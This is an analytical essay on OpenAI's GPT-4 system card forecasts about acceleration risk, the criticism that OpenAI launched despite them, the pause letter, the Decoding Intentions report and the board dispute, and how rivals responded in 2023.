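OpenAI based its doubts about quiet publicity on unnamed "recent deployments", of which ChatGPT is the most likely. The doubts concerned "novel accessible capabilities", and in ChatGPT's launch post OpenAI (2022) had hoped that "an accessible interface" would bring in useful feedback. The plural "deployments" suggests that the company had at least one other release in mind, possibly DALL-E 2, an image generator that also attracted a lot of attention in 2022.

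OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). The team called it a "low-key research preview". In follow-up messages reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman described it as an early demo with many limitations, but predicted that language interfaces would be "a big deal". The launch post listed five limitations, starting with the chatbot's tendency to write plausible nonsense.

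Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, said of ChatGPT, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance" (Heaven, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*). ChatGPT's launch was so quiet that many employees missed it, including some who worked on safety, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quotes.

In an internal poll that The Verge describes, most staff guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when somebody suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. The Atlantic article mentions a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, with a highest guess of 100,000, so the two accounts may concern different polls.

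The low guesses were reasonable, because about 50 friends and relatives of the team had tried a prototype, and Fedus recalled that only about a tenth of them used it every day. Brockman similarly told Kahn (2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*) that early testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about.

Users in Japan crashed the ChatGPT site within hours of its launch, while the researchers in San Francisco slept. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, twenty times the top of the range most staff had guessed. Roose later reported 30 million users, at which point the site was getting about five million visits a day. A figure of 100 million also circulated, but it came from a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions, and Willison thought Roose's number was much more reliable. Altman said in January that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less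 of hype".

### How much one quiet launch can prove

ChatGPT became famous without a publicity campaign, but nobody knows how much more attention it would have received if OpenAI had launched it loudly. More publicity might have made little difference to the number of users in the first few days, when the servers were already overloaded. It might have had more effect on investors and rival executives, whose reactions OpenAI had more reason to worry about than the number of users.

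The closest available comparison is a chatbot that OpenAI demonstrated earlier in 2022 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. The Verge reports that the chatbot generated virtually no buzz. The demonstration attracted much less attention than a free website with almost no promotion, which suggests that access matters more than publicity. But the audience at Build was narrower, and the chatbot may have been worse.

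ChatGPT's technology also supports OpenAI's view. The model it was built on had finished training in early 2022, and staff saw the chatbot as a more polished version of technology that was already two years old. Much of the change in November was in how easily people could use it. People can use a free chat page without programming or approval, and they can easily copy its answers into tweets, which can create publicity that the company does not control.

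Still, ChatGPT was a poor test of whether quiet publicity can slow a race. By their own accounts, staff kept the launch modest because they expected little from the product and knew its faults. The launch also didn't stay quiet, because within days Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached a million users. That was an impressive performance claim, and OpenAI could have chosen not to publish it.

The lesson also may not carry over well to GPT-4. ChatGPT was free to anyone who signed up, while GPT-4 was available to paying subscribers, who had a message limit, and to programmers admitted from a waiting list. Digital Trends' *Here's how to rewatch the first public demo of ChatGPT-4* notes that the free version of ChatGPT stayed on GPT-3.5. Most people therefore could not try GPT-4 under its own name on launch day, and those who could might not have noticed much difference in an ordinary conversation.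 They learned what was new largely from test scores, demonstrations and other people's reports, so OpenAI's publicity choices probably mattered more for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT.

The image feature is the clearest case where OpenAI could have launched more quietly. At launch, the company offered it only through Be My Eyes, but Brockman demonstrated it publicly. OpenAI's doubts about quiet publicity do not apply here, because the ability was new and most people could not yet use it. The company could have waited to show it until they could. Microsoft's German branch had already let slip that GPT-4 would handle more than text, but watching a model build a website from a handwritten note is far more persuasive than reading that it can take images.

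A quiet launch would probably have reduced the attention only somewhat. Subscribers would have started posting GPT-4's answers within hours, as GPT-3's testers did in 2020, and by March 2023 such posts had a much larger audience.

### Less publicity or less access

OpenAI's phrase "can be limited" leaves open that quieter publicity has some effect. Even a small effect can be worthwhile if the measure costs little, and leaving out the livestream and the exam percentiles would have cost little compared with six months of lost sales. In the launch post, OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained", so it could not have served many extra customers right away. A quieter launch might still have hurt it over a longer period, since publicity also attracts investors, staff and programmers choosing which model to build on.

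If quiet publicity fails because access is easy, OpenAI could have restricted access, as it had with GPT-3. It approved GPT-3 customers individually, reviewed each application before it went live, and planned to widen access gradually. Its stated reasons were about misuse, but the same controls could have slowed the spread of excitement about GPT-4. For example, OpenAI might have begun with a few hundred approved organisations and left GPT-4 out of the ChatGPT subscription for some months.

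Limiting GPT-4 to a small group at first might not have kept the launch quiet. GPT-3's testers were a small, approved group, and they still produced the hype that Altman complained about. OpenAI would probably also have had to forbid early users to share what GPT-4 wrote. That rule would have made it harder for independent researchers to report faults, and OpenAI would have learned less from a small group than from the public.

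The forecasters may have considered some of this, because OpenAI had asked them about the method of commercialisation, which partly determines who can use a model. A prediction comparing a paid subscription with a closed trial would have been more useful than one about publicity alone, particularly to a company that had just gained a million users from a single tweet.

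## The charge that OpenAI acted against its own findings

OpenAI did not wait another six months, and it announced GPT-4 more loudly than GPT-3. Some readers concluded that the company had disregarded what its own forecasters told it. Their charge consists of four claims and a conclusion:

1. OpenAI called racing a concern "of particular importance".
2. Its forecasters predicted that a further six-month delay and quieter publicity would reduce acceleration.
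3. OpenAI did neither.
4. It published no reason that outweighs the prediction.

OpenAI's conduct therefore did not match its stated concern.

A commenter in the *GPT-4* thread on LessWrong made most of this case in March 2023, after quoting section 2.12. The commenter accepted that OpenAI understood arms races and disliked them "for all the right reasons", but saw "a very obvious gap" between its worries and its actions. OpenAI had explained why it didn't rely on quiet communications, but the commenter put four question marks where its reason for not waiting should have been, and later guessed that OpenAI expected little benefit from waiting longer.

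The commenter was a little unfair to the forecasters about publicity, summarizing OpenAI's explanation as being that quietness "didn't work for ChatGPT". OpenAI had written only that the effectiveness of a quiet launch "can be limited", which is a reason to expect less from one but doesn't justify choosing a loud launch instead.

### How much the concern committed OpenAI to

OpenAI's statements about racing are on record, so a defender can dispute only their significance. The system card could call racing a concern of particular importance without putting it above every other concern, and acceleration was one of twelve risks the card listed. The charter passage in the footnote was also about the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI did not think GPT-4 was close to that.

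The point about the charter doesn't help OpenAI much, because the company commissioned forecasts about GPT-4 itself, which would be odd if the danger belonged to a later stage.

The first point is better. OpenAI could consider racing particularly important and still launch GPT-4 without hypocrisy, just as a hospital can consider infection particularly important and still operate on patients because leaving them untreated may be worse. But people would object if the hospital learned that a simple change would prevent many infections and didn't make it or explain why. Calling racing important therefore committed OpenAI to giving it weight, and whether OpenAI did so depends on what it learned from the forecasters and how it responded.

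### What the prediction can support

The claim about the forecasters matches the GPT-4 system card, but OpenAI never published the size of the predicted effect. If the effect was small, the company could have taken the risk of racing very seriously and still launched in March.

Calling the predictions "findings" also overstates what they were. OpenAI reported what its forecasters expected, did not say that it agreed, and called the method experimental. Asking for the forecasters' advice did not oblige OpenAI to follow it.

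On the other hand, OpenAI expressed no doubt about the predicted benefit of delay, though in the next sentence it expressed a specific doubt about quiet publicity. It was writing for publication on launch day, when a good rebuttal would have been useful. The lack of one is only weak evidence that OpenAI believed the prediction, but it makes it harder to argue that OpenAI had examined the benefit of waiting and found it unconvincing.

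### Whether OpenAI did neither

The replies on LessWrong were mostly about whether OpenAI had failed to delay. Another commenter objected that the text was unclear about whether OpenAI had delayed the release because of the forecasters, and for how long. The critic then noticed that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, which roughly matched the eight months of safety work in the card's original wording. The critic promised to edit the first comment "to be fairer".

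The other commenter did not think this settled the matter in OpenAI's favour. If OpenAI had released the model after twelve months, it could have written that it had spent twelve months testing and improving it. A developer can always find more to test, so the length of the work doesn't show how much of it was necessary. The two commenters finally agreed that they could not tell how much of the wait OpenAI had needed anyway and how much, if any, was due to the forecasters or the fear of acceleration.

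That uncertainty matters less to the charge than it seems to, because the critics need to show only that OpenAI did not take the further wait its forecasters considered, even if the forecasts had some influence. If the forecasters had already persuaded OpenAI to wait for part of the six months, OpenAI would have had strong reason to mention this in the card as evidence of good faith.

A defender could also argue that OpenAI restrained the race by withholding details about its models. *GPT-4: What we (I) know about it*, a LessWrong post by Robert_AIZI from the day after the launch, complained that OpenAI was no longer open about how its models worked. One reader, TinkerBird, replied that this was "fantastic" because other developers could no longer use OpenAI's work to improve their own. OpenAI can claim some credit for that effect, but not for following the prediction, since it withheld the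 details mainly to protect itself from competitors.

### Whether OpenAI gave a reason

The weakest of the four claims is that OpenAI published no reason that outweighs the prediction. OpenAI did publish a reason for launching, which is that it learns from how people use its models.

OpenAI later made the argument more fully in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a single, sudden change. In that case, developers can only practise for that moment, and they end up treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities justify. OpenAI gave the example of GPT-2, which it had at first withheld for fear of malicious use. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next one safe by learning from the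 current one. On this view, delaying GPT-4 by six months would also have delayed the lessons OpenAI needed for the next model.

This is a serious reason, and someone who accepts it can regard the launch as the safer choice. But it supports releasing models in general and gives no reason to launch GPT-4 in March rather than September. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse, so its change of mind about that model doesn't address concerns about racing. And a statement written long after the launch can't show what the company weighed beforehand.

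Whether OpenAI's reasons outweigh the prediction depends on the size of the predicted effect, which OpenAI knows but its critics don't. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI never showed its reasons were strong enough, but they can't establish that the reasons were too weak. The other three claims can be assessed from the card's text and the public record of the launch alone.

The charge would be much easier to defend if its last claim were that OpenAI never explained how it weighed the prediction against its reasons for launching. That claim is true, but it shows only that OpenAI failed to explain its decision. It leaves open whether the decision was inconsistent with OpenAI's concern about racing.

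The charge may also be stronger for quiet publicity than for the delay. OpenAI gave no reason against the delay, but waiting would have been expensive and would have kept a useful product from people. It did give a reason against relying on quiet publicity, but a weak one, given how little the measure would have required. Critics who want to show that OpenAI gave racing too little weight might do better to start with the livestream than with the launch date.

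Much of the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. People who see GPT-4 as an ordinary product will expect critics to show that the launch did harm. People who think OpenAI was imposing a risk on everyone else will expect it to show that the risk was worth taking, and will count its silence against it. OpenAI's own words support the second, stricter standard, because it wrote that each part of acceleration risk would increase the dangers of AI to society.

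### Credit for publishing the prediction

The critics' best evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which voluntarily published a prediction that counted against its own launch. If the company had left out two sentences, no outsider would have known that it had asked forecasters about a delay. A company that only wanted to look careful could have reported only that it had studied acceleration and spent months on safety.

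There is also a practical reason to give OpenAI credit. If companies were criticized for disclosing awkward forecasts while rivals that never commissioned any escaped criticism, companies would stop commissioning such forecasts or keep them private. Critics of the launch would then have helped spread a bad norm of the kind OpenAI warned about.

OpenAI disclosed the acceleration forecasts, but they had no visible effect on the launch, whereas its tests for harmful answers led to changes in GPT-4 before it went on sale. The disclosure also came too late for anyone outside the company to argue for a different date, and it left out the figures they would have needed to judge the date afterwards. It would be fair to praise OpenAI for publishing the prediction and still ask for the missing explanation.

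### Critics of the race as a whole

Other critics made their case without the forecasts. Jim Babcock, who writes on LessWrong as jimrandomh, drafted a comment about GPT-4 for the technology forum Hacker News, but was too late for anyone there to see it. He posted it on LessWrong instead and urged others to write similar comments under major announcements, so that companies would get less praise for racing.

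Babcock called GPT-4 impressive and probably useful, and wrote that he would have had nothing but praise for such a tool in almost any other field. He objected that AI developers were in two races. They were competing with one another to build the most capable systems, and capabilities were growing faster than alignment research, the effort to understand and control those systems. He thought OpenAI was the main force in the first race, more because it was "pushing the hardest for productization" than because its models were far ahead. With so many companies so close together, he feared that none would be able to stop when it mattered.

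A comment by the writer Gwern under Robert_AIZI's post supports part of this. Gwern recalled that OpenAI had no real competition in 2020 and 2021 because everyone else with a plausibly comparable model kept it private. If so, other developers could build such models before they felt pressure to sell them. That fits Babcock's view that products drive the race, but it does not show how much of the later pressure came from GPT-4 rather than ChatGPT.

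Babcock also accepted OpenAI's argument that researchers learn from real models. He wrote that alignment research had gone slowly five years earlier, partly because researchers had no suitable systems to experiment on, and that it had flourished since GPT-3 provided one. But he disagreed that researchers needed a steady supply of stronger models, and concluded that developers should stop making more powerful systems for a few years and study those they had.

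Babcock also quoted OpenAI's promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to change course if the downsides of continuous deployment grew too large, and thought they already had. He hoped OpenAI would at least slow down at GPT-4, and wanted the promise to be "more than lip service".

This criticism is broader than the charge based on section 2.12 and harder to prove. It could still be right if the forecasts were worthless, but it depends on how near dangerous AI was and how much of the race OpenAI caused. One reader replied that they disagreed because of a different view of AI risk. A September launch would probably not have satisfied Babcock, since he wanted a halt of several years.

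Before GPT-4 came out, Scott Alexander had made a related complaint about OpenAI's planning post. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared the company to an oil producer that doesn't regret its past drilling and has no plans to stop, yet promises to get everything right at some indefinite time in the future. He wondered whether such a company was lying, or whether it was sincere but its profits would lead it to wait forever for final proof of the crisis.

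The second possibility fits section 2.12 better than an accusation of bad faith does. OpenAI could have worried sincerely about racing and still found, at each launch, that the evidence was too experimental to justify waiting. Each launch would look reasonable on its own, but the concern would never change anything. But a company that correctly judged each launch's effect to be small would behave the same way. Only a threshold set in advance could distinguish the two cases, and the card contains none.

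Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, objected to racing, though she did not share the worry about powerful future systems. She described "toxic competition" and a "race to the bottom" as companies tried to keep their dominance, and feared that they were releasing products before anyone fully understood how the products behaved or how people might misuse them. She wanted regulators to deal with present harms before distant ones. The important part of acceleration risk for her would be the fall in safety standards, while Babcock was at least as worried about timelines.

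### The letter asking for a six-month pause

Later in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

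This pause and the delay in section 2.12 would have stopped different things, and the letter does not mention the forecasts. The two are easy to confuse because both were six months long and both were responses to racing.

| | The delay the forecasters considered | The pause the letter asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Who would wait | OpenAI | Every AI laboratory |
| What would stop | The launch of a model that OpenAI had already trained | The training of more powerful models |
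| What could continue | Training GPT-4's successor | Selling and using GPT-4 |
| How long | A further six months | At least six months |
| What the time was for | Reducing acceleration | Agreeing on shared safety rules that independent experts would check |

OpenAI could have accepted either proposal and rejected the other. The pause would not have affected GPT-4, which was already trained and on sale. In April, Altman criticised the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, but he also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". OpenAI was therefore doing part of what the signatories wanted, at least for a while, though it had not made the commitment they asked for.

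A company that delays a launch alone gives its rivals time to catch up. The pause avoids this objection because the leader keeps its lead if every laboratory stops training. The signatories therefore wanted a pause that was public, verifiable and included all the key developers, and asked governments to impose one if the companies would not agree. The need to include every key developer also made the pause much harder to bring about than a delay to GPT-4's launch, which OpenAI could have chosen without persuading Google or the US government.

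The overhang argument is also stronger against a pause in training than against a delay in launching a finished model. Someone who takes overhangs seriously might therefore oppose the letter and still think OpenAI should have waited until September to launch GPT-4.

Like Babcock, the signatories tried to hold OpenAI to its own words. They quoted a line from its planning post saying that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. "That point is now," they wrote. The passage named no date or condition, so OpenAI could disagree about the timing without contradicting itself. The critics who cited section 2.12 had a more definite basis for their charge, because the forecasters had considered a specific model and length of delay.

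### *Decoding Intentions*

Seven months after the launch, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*. They asked when outsiders should believe statements like OpenAI's, rather than whether OpenAI had acted in line with its own. The report is mainly advice for governments. It starts from the danger that rivals competing over AI will misread one another's intentions, and looks for ways to make promises believable.

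Their answer is the costly signal, which is believable because going back on it would hurt the sender. CSET describes four ways to create one:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, for example to test AI models, so that breaking it would be embarrassing.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, such as the continuing work of letting others verify an AI system.
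- Reducible costs come at the beginning, but the sender can recover them later if it acts in the right way. Investment in AI models that people can interpret is one example.

The report applies these ideas to military AI, to governments' promises of "democratic AI", and to companies that release large language models, where it discusses GPT-4's system card. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged that researchers interested in the model's risks had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They thought OpenAI's other actions, above all the release of ChatGPT, had overshadowed it.

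The paper qualified its criticism of ChatGPT's release by noting that customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely, which was presumably why OpenAI saw no need for such detailed safety testing. But ChatGPT's success created urgency in large technology companies, and competitors tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to release products faster. The paper said the result seemed "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also mentioned complaints about copyright, the working conditions of data labellers, and how easily users got around the models' safeguards.

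The LessWrong critic compared a prediction about GPT-4 with the launch of GPT-4, whereas Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared what OpenAI said in one document with the effects of ChatGPT, which it had released months earlier and with different expectations. They did not have to show that OpenAI knew what ChatGPT would do, because an action can damage a company's credibility even if the company never meant it as a message. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists among the main lessons that not all signals are intentional.

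Their framework gives a mixed result when applied to section 2.12. OpenAI gave up nothing by expressing concern about racing. Publishing the forecasters' prediction hurt its reputation, as the reaction on LessWrong showed, which makes that disclosure more believable than the rest of the section. But OpenAI made no commitment about future launches that it could later break. Waiting six months would have been a more convincing signal than anything OpenAI could have written, because it would have required a far greater sacrifice. A quieter launch would have been a poor signal because it would have required little sacrifice and few people would have noticed it.

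### The contrast with Anthropic and Altman's objection

The report cited Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as its example of a more convincing signal. According to the report, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given the same motive, saying in a podcast interview reported by NDTV that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely.

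Some LessWrong users doubted that Anthropic had slowed the race at all. One guessed that its existence had shortened AI timelines by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without the competition. Another thought it unclear whether keeping Claude private had prevented much racing, since word of its abilities had apparently reached OpenAI's staff, and put the chance that this had helped inspire ChatGPT at about 30%. These are guesses by outsiders. Even if they are right, the report's point about sincerity stands, because a company's sacrifice can show what it wants even when the sacrifice doesn't work.

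The contrast caused trouble because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. Altman met her to discuss it a few weeks before the board dismissed him in November 2023. In an email to colleagues, he complained that the report seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and did not feel they agreed about "the damage of all this". In his view, "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

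Altman thought the timing particularly dangerous because the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. The New York Times, which saw the email, reported that the investigation concerned the data OpenAI had used to build its technology, while Futurism, summarising the Times's report, connected it with a breach of users' personal data. In either case, a regulator might give more attention to doubts about OpenAI's conduct if they came from one of the company's own directors.

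Toner defended the report as academic work on how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies. According to people familiar with the matter, she told the board that she wished she had phrased parts of it better and had not expected people outside her field to read it. Altman's objection is partly reasonable, since directors usually raise criticism in private. But OpenAI's board had a duty to the company's mission rather than to its investors, and a director who could never publicly compare OpenAI's safety practices with a competitor's would serve that mission less well. Altman's objection, as reported, also did not identify any factual error in the report.

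The disagreement soon led senior figures at OpenAI, including Sutskever, to discuss whether to remove Toner from the board. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report that Altman had set directors against one another to force her out. Toner made a similar allegation in May 2024. According to *OpenAI Helen Toner Explains Why Sam Altman Was Fired*, she said that Altman had started lying to other directors after her report appeared and had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

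The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it, and the evidence does not support reading the dismissal as a verdict on OpenAI's part in the race. The quarrels also began before the report. Willison notes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should fill empty seats. Altman returned within days, after employees threatened to leave en masse, and Toner resigned. She wrote afterwards that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023).

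## What rivals did after the launch, and later attempts to weigh such effects

OpenAI never named the indicators it gave its forecasters, but release dates, investment, safety reviews and surveys about AI timelines are reasonable substitutes. Most of these moved towards faster development in 2023. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out only fifteen weeks apart, so it is hard to tell which one a rival was responding to, and some of the clearest changes came before GPT-4's launch.

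The last column of the table is a judgement based on how long such projects take and when the company first announced them.

| Event | Date | Timing relative to GPT-4's launch | Could a six-month delay have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google speeds up its ethics reviews | Reported 20 January 2023 | Before | No |
| Meta forms a group for generative AI products | 27 February 2023 | Before | No |
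| Baidu presents its chatbot, Ernie Bot | 16 March 2023 | Two days after, but announced in February | Hardly |
| Google opens its chatbot, Bard, to the public | 21 March 2023 | One week after, but announced in February | Hardly |
| Google merges its two main AI laboratories | 20 April 2023 | Five weeks after | Perhaps the date |
| Google announces the PaLM 2 model | 10 May 2023 | Eight weeks after | Probably not |
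| Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic | 25 September 2023 | Six months after | Possibly |
| Google presents its Gemini models | 6 December 2023 | Almost nine months after | Possibly |
| Anthropic releases Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | Almost a year after | Possibly |

### American rivals' releases

Rivals were already well into developing the models they released in the spring of 2023 when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 may have changed what Google said about Bard, or moved Bard's public release by a few days, but it can't have been the reason Google built Bard.

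Gemini is a better candidate. The Information reported that Google's two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, were working on it together by late March, and Google said in May that it was still training the model. When Google presented Gemini in December, it compared the largest version with GPT-4 test by test. GPT-4 gave Google a standard to beat, though Google was probably hurrying because of ChatGPT.

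If OpenAI had waited until September, that score would have stayed secret for another six months. Google might have settled for a weaker model or released one sooner, since beating GPT-3.5 was easier. But Google knew from rumours that GPT-4 was coming, so it may have aimed well above GPT-3.5 anyway.

Rivals took about a year to catch up. In late March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became the first model to overtake GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. That timing is consistent with rivals having started work either when they saw GPT-4 or after ChatGPT's release, sixteen months before Opus took the lead.

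A delay would also have put more pressure on OpenAI to release GPT-4. Google's PaLM 2 came out in May 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in July, and OpenAI would have had only GPT-3.5 to compete with them. It had rushed out ChatGPT because it feared that others would upstage it. By July it would have had much more reason to fear that, and a finished model ready to release. Anyone forecasting the effect of a six-month delay had to assume that OpenAI would keep to it.

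### Investment

According to Stanford's AI Index, private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times the 2022 total, while private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly. Investors were therefore moving money towards products like ChatGPT and GPT-4. The figure covers all of 2023, so it can't be used to separate GPT-4's effect from ChatGPT's.

On 24 May 2023, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, forecast sales of about $11 billion for the next quarter, over 50% more than analysts expected. It attributed the jump to demand for generative AI. Companies had placed those orders within six months of ChatGPT's release and ten weeks of GPT-4's.

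GPT-4 plausibly added to ChatGPT's effect. ChatGPT showed that people wanted a chatbot, but it ran on an older model. GPT-4 was evidence that a bigger training run would produce a much better product, and a company needs to believe that before it spends billions on chips. A delay might therefore have mattered more for investment than for any release in 2023, and its effect would have appeared a year or two later, when the chips were in use.

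Amazon's investment in Anthropic shows how hard such dates are to interpret. Amazon announced it about ten days after the six-month delay would have ended. Deals of this size take months to negotiate, so if GPT-4 had launched in September, the two companies would have been negotiating while GPT-3.5 was still OpenAI's best public model. Amazon might have felt less need for a partner, or might have thought Anthropic had a better chance of winning.

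### China and other countries

OpenAI expected GPT-4's international effect to come mostly from greater demand for competing products abroad. China is the obvious place to look for this demand, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there.

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, confirmed on 7 February 2023 that it was building Ernie Bot and would finish testing it in March. Its chief executive, Robin Li, presented the chatbot two days after GPT-4's launch, using recorded demonstrations. Li admitted that it wasn't perfect and said Baidu was presenting it because of market demand. This is close to what OpenAI meant by racing dynamics, but Baidu had chosen March before GPT-4's scores were public. Alibaba, which had confirmed in February that it was testing its own model, followed on 11 April.

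Reuters reported in May 2023 that Chinese state-run research institutes had counted 30 large language models released in China in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in roughly the first five months of 2023. At that pace, the 2023 total would have been about 46. The count includes models that developers must have started before ChatGPT's release, and it gives small academic models the same weight as major commercial ones. Much of the Chinese effort predated both ChatGPT and GPT-4, as the 2021 figure shows.

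Two government policies probably affected Chinese developers more than the timing of GPT-4's launch did. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. China's regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, and Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to the general public until 31 August, after the final rules had taken effect. Baidu would still have needed regulatory approval if GPT-4 had been delayed. In October 2023 Li claimed that a new version, Ernie 4.0, was in no way inferior to GPT-4, so by then Chinese companies were measuring themselves against GPT-4.

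Britain is a clearer example of national demand. On 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's launch, the government announced a taskforce to build up "sovereign" capability in models of this kind, so the plan can't have been a response to the launch. It gave the taskforce £100 million in April. By November the taskforce, first meant to help Britain compete, had become the AI Safety Institute, which does safety research and tests other developers' models.

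### Safety reviews

Google's faster approval route is the best-documented case of a rival lowering its safety standards, or at least the time it allowed for them. The New York Times reported the plan on 20 January 2023, citing a slide presentation and people with knowledge of the plans. Google intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Through the new route, called the "green lane", the employees who check that its technology is fair and ethical would approve products more quickly. Google planned to show more than 20 new products that year.

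All this happened seven weeks after ChatGPT's release and almost eight weeks before GPT-4's, so delaying GPT-4 could not have prevented it. A delay could only have affected how long the faster route stayed in use, or how much pressure reviewers felt while using it.

The pressure on Google's reviewers apparently continued. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that members of the review team had judged Bard unready and that a senior manager had overruled them. The manager replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. By either account, the review made the release more cautious but didn't postpone it. Google had already announced Bard in February, so postponing it would have been embarrassing.

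Microsoft's case began even earlier, in October 2022, when it cut a team that worked on the ethics of its products from about 30 people to seven. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, an executive told the team that the pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very, very high". Microsoft dismissed the rest of the team in March 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. ChatGPT had not launched yet in October 2022, but Microsoft probably already knew what GPT-4 could do. If so, GPT-4 was affecting Microsoft's safety work before OpenAI launched it, and a later launch would not have prevented that.

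Other standards improved after GPT-4 came out. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have outside experts test their models before release. Anthropic published a policy in September that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities, and OpenAI published a similar one in December. The companies were responding to public alarm as well as to the technology, and GPT-4 had caused much of that alarm. Launching it six months later might have delayed these commitments too. Anyone who counts the green lane as a harm of early launches should also count these commitments as a benefit.

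### Norms about publishing

OpenAI declined to describe how it built GPT-4, and at first glance this practice seems to have spread quickly. Google disclosed in 2022 that its first PaLM model had 540 billion parameters, but in the PaLM 2 report, released eight weeks after GPT-4's launch, it withheld the model's size and design details.

But Google had changed its policy before GPT-4's launch. In February 2023 its head of AI research told staff that the company would hold back research papers until it had used the work in products, The Washington Post reported. That was a response to ChatGPT, which built on techniques Google had published. GPT-4's report may still have made secrecy more respectable, since the leading company now practiced it openly.

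### Published timelines

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest regular survey of AI researchers before and after both launches. In the summer of 2022, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. By October 2023, the date for a 50% chance had moved to 2047, thirteen years earlier.

Researchers had therefore changed their forecasts a lot, but that doesn't show that powerful AI would arrive sooner. If it was always going to arrive in 2040 and GPT-4 merely convinced people of this, the survey results would have shifted just as far without any acceleration, and the launch would have done some good by warning people earlier. Acceleration risk is the possibility that a launch attracts money and talent and so brings the date forward. A survey can't distinguish between these two explanations, or separate GPT-4's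 effect from ChatGPT's.

GPT-4 played a larger part in changing the mind of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. MIT Technology Review described him as stunned by what models like GPT-4 could do, and he said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. If OpenAI had waited until September to release GPT-4, he might have given his warning later.

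### Scoring the forecasts

These events can't show whether OpenAI's forecasters were right about a September launch, since it never took place. Scoring their predictions for the March launch would require the exact wording of the questions. Google, for example, presented Gemini on 6 December 2023 and put a medium-sized version into Bard that day, but it did not open Gemini Ultra, the version it compared with GPT-4, until 8 February 2024. By the end of 2023, a rival had announced a comparable model but none had released one, so a forecast of 70% would look good if the question was about an announcement and bad if it was about a release.

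The indicators above support a large benefit from waiting more strongly for investment and the models that arrived a year later than for safety reviews and the first wave of chatbots, which ChatGPT had already set off.

### The promised estimates

OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that it was "researching and developing more reliable acceleration estimates", but it gave no method or date for them and did not promise to publish them. It described its continuing work on the model's economic effects in some detail, listing experiments on how workers perform with GPT-4, surveys of users and businesses, and a programme to give researchers access.

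The later system cards don't contain such estimates. In the GPT-4o card, from August 2024, OpenAI discusses possible societal impacts, including people's emotional reliance on the model and its use in health care. The card mentions the acceleration of science but has no section on racing between developers. OpenAI (2025) opens the GPT-4.5 card by reporting no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models, although GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model yet. This finding compares what the models can do, so a frantic response at Google to the release wouldn't change it. The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, has no section on acceleration either.

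OpenAI has not explained the omission. It may have continued the research privately, or it may have decided that the question could no longer be answered, because by 2024 several companies were releasing leading models every few months, which made the effect of any one launch harder to isolate.

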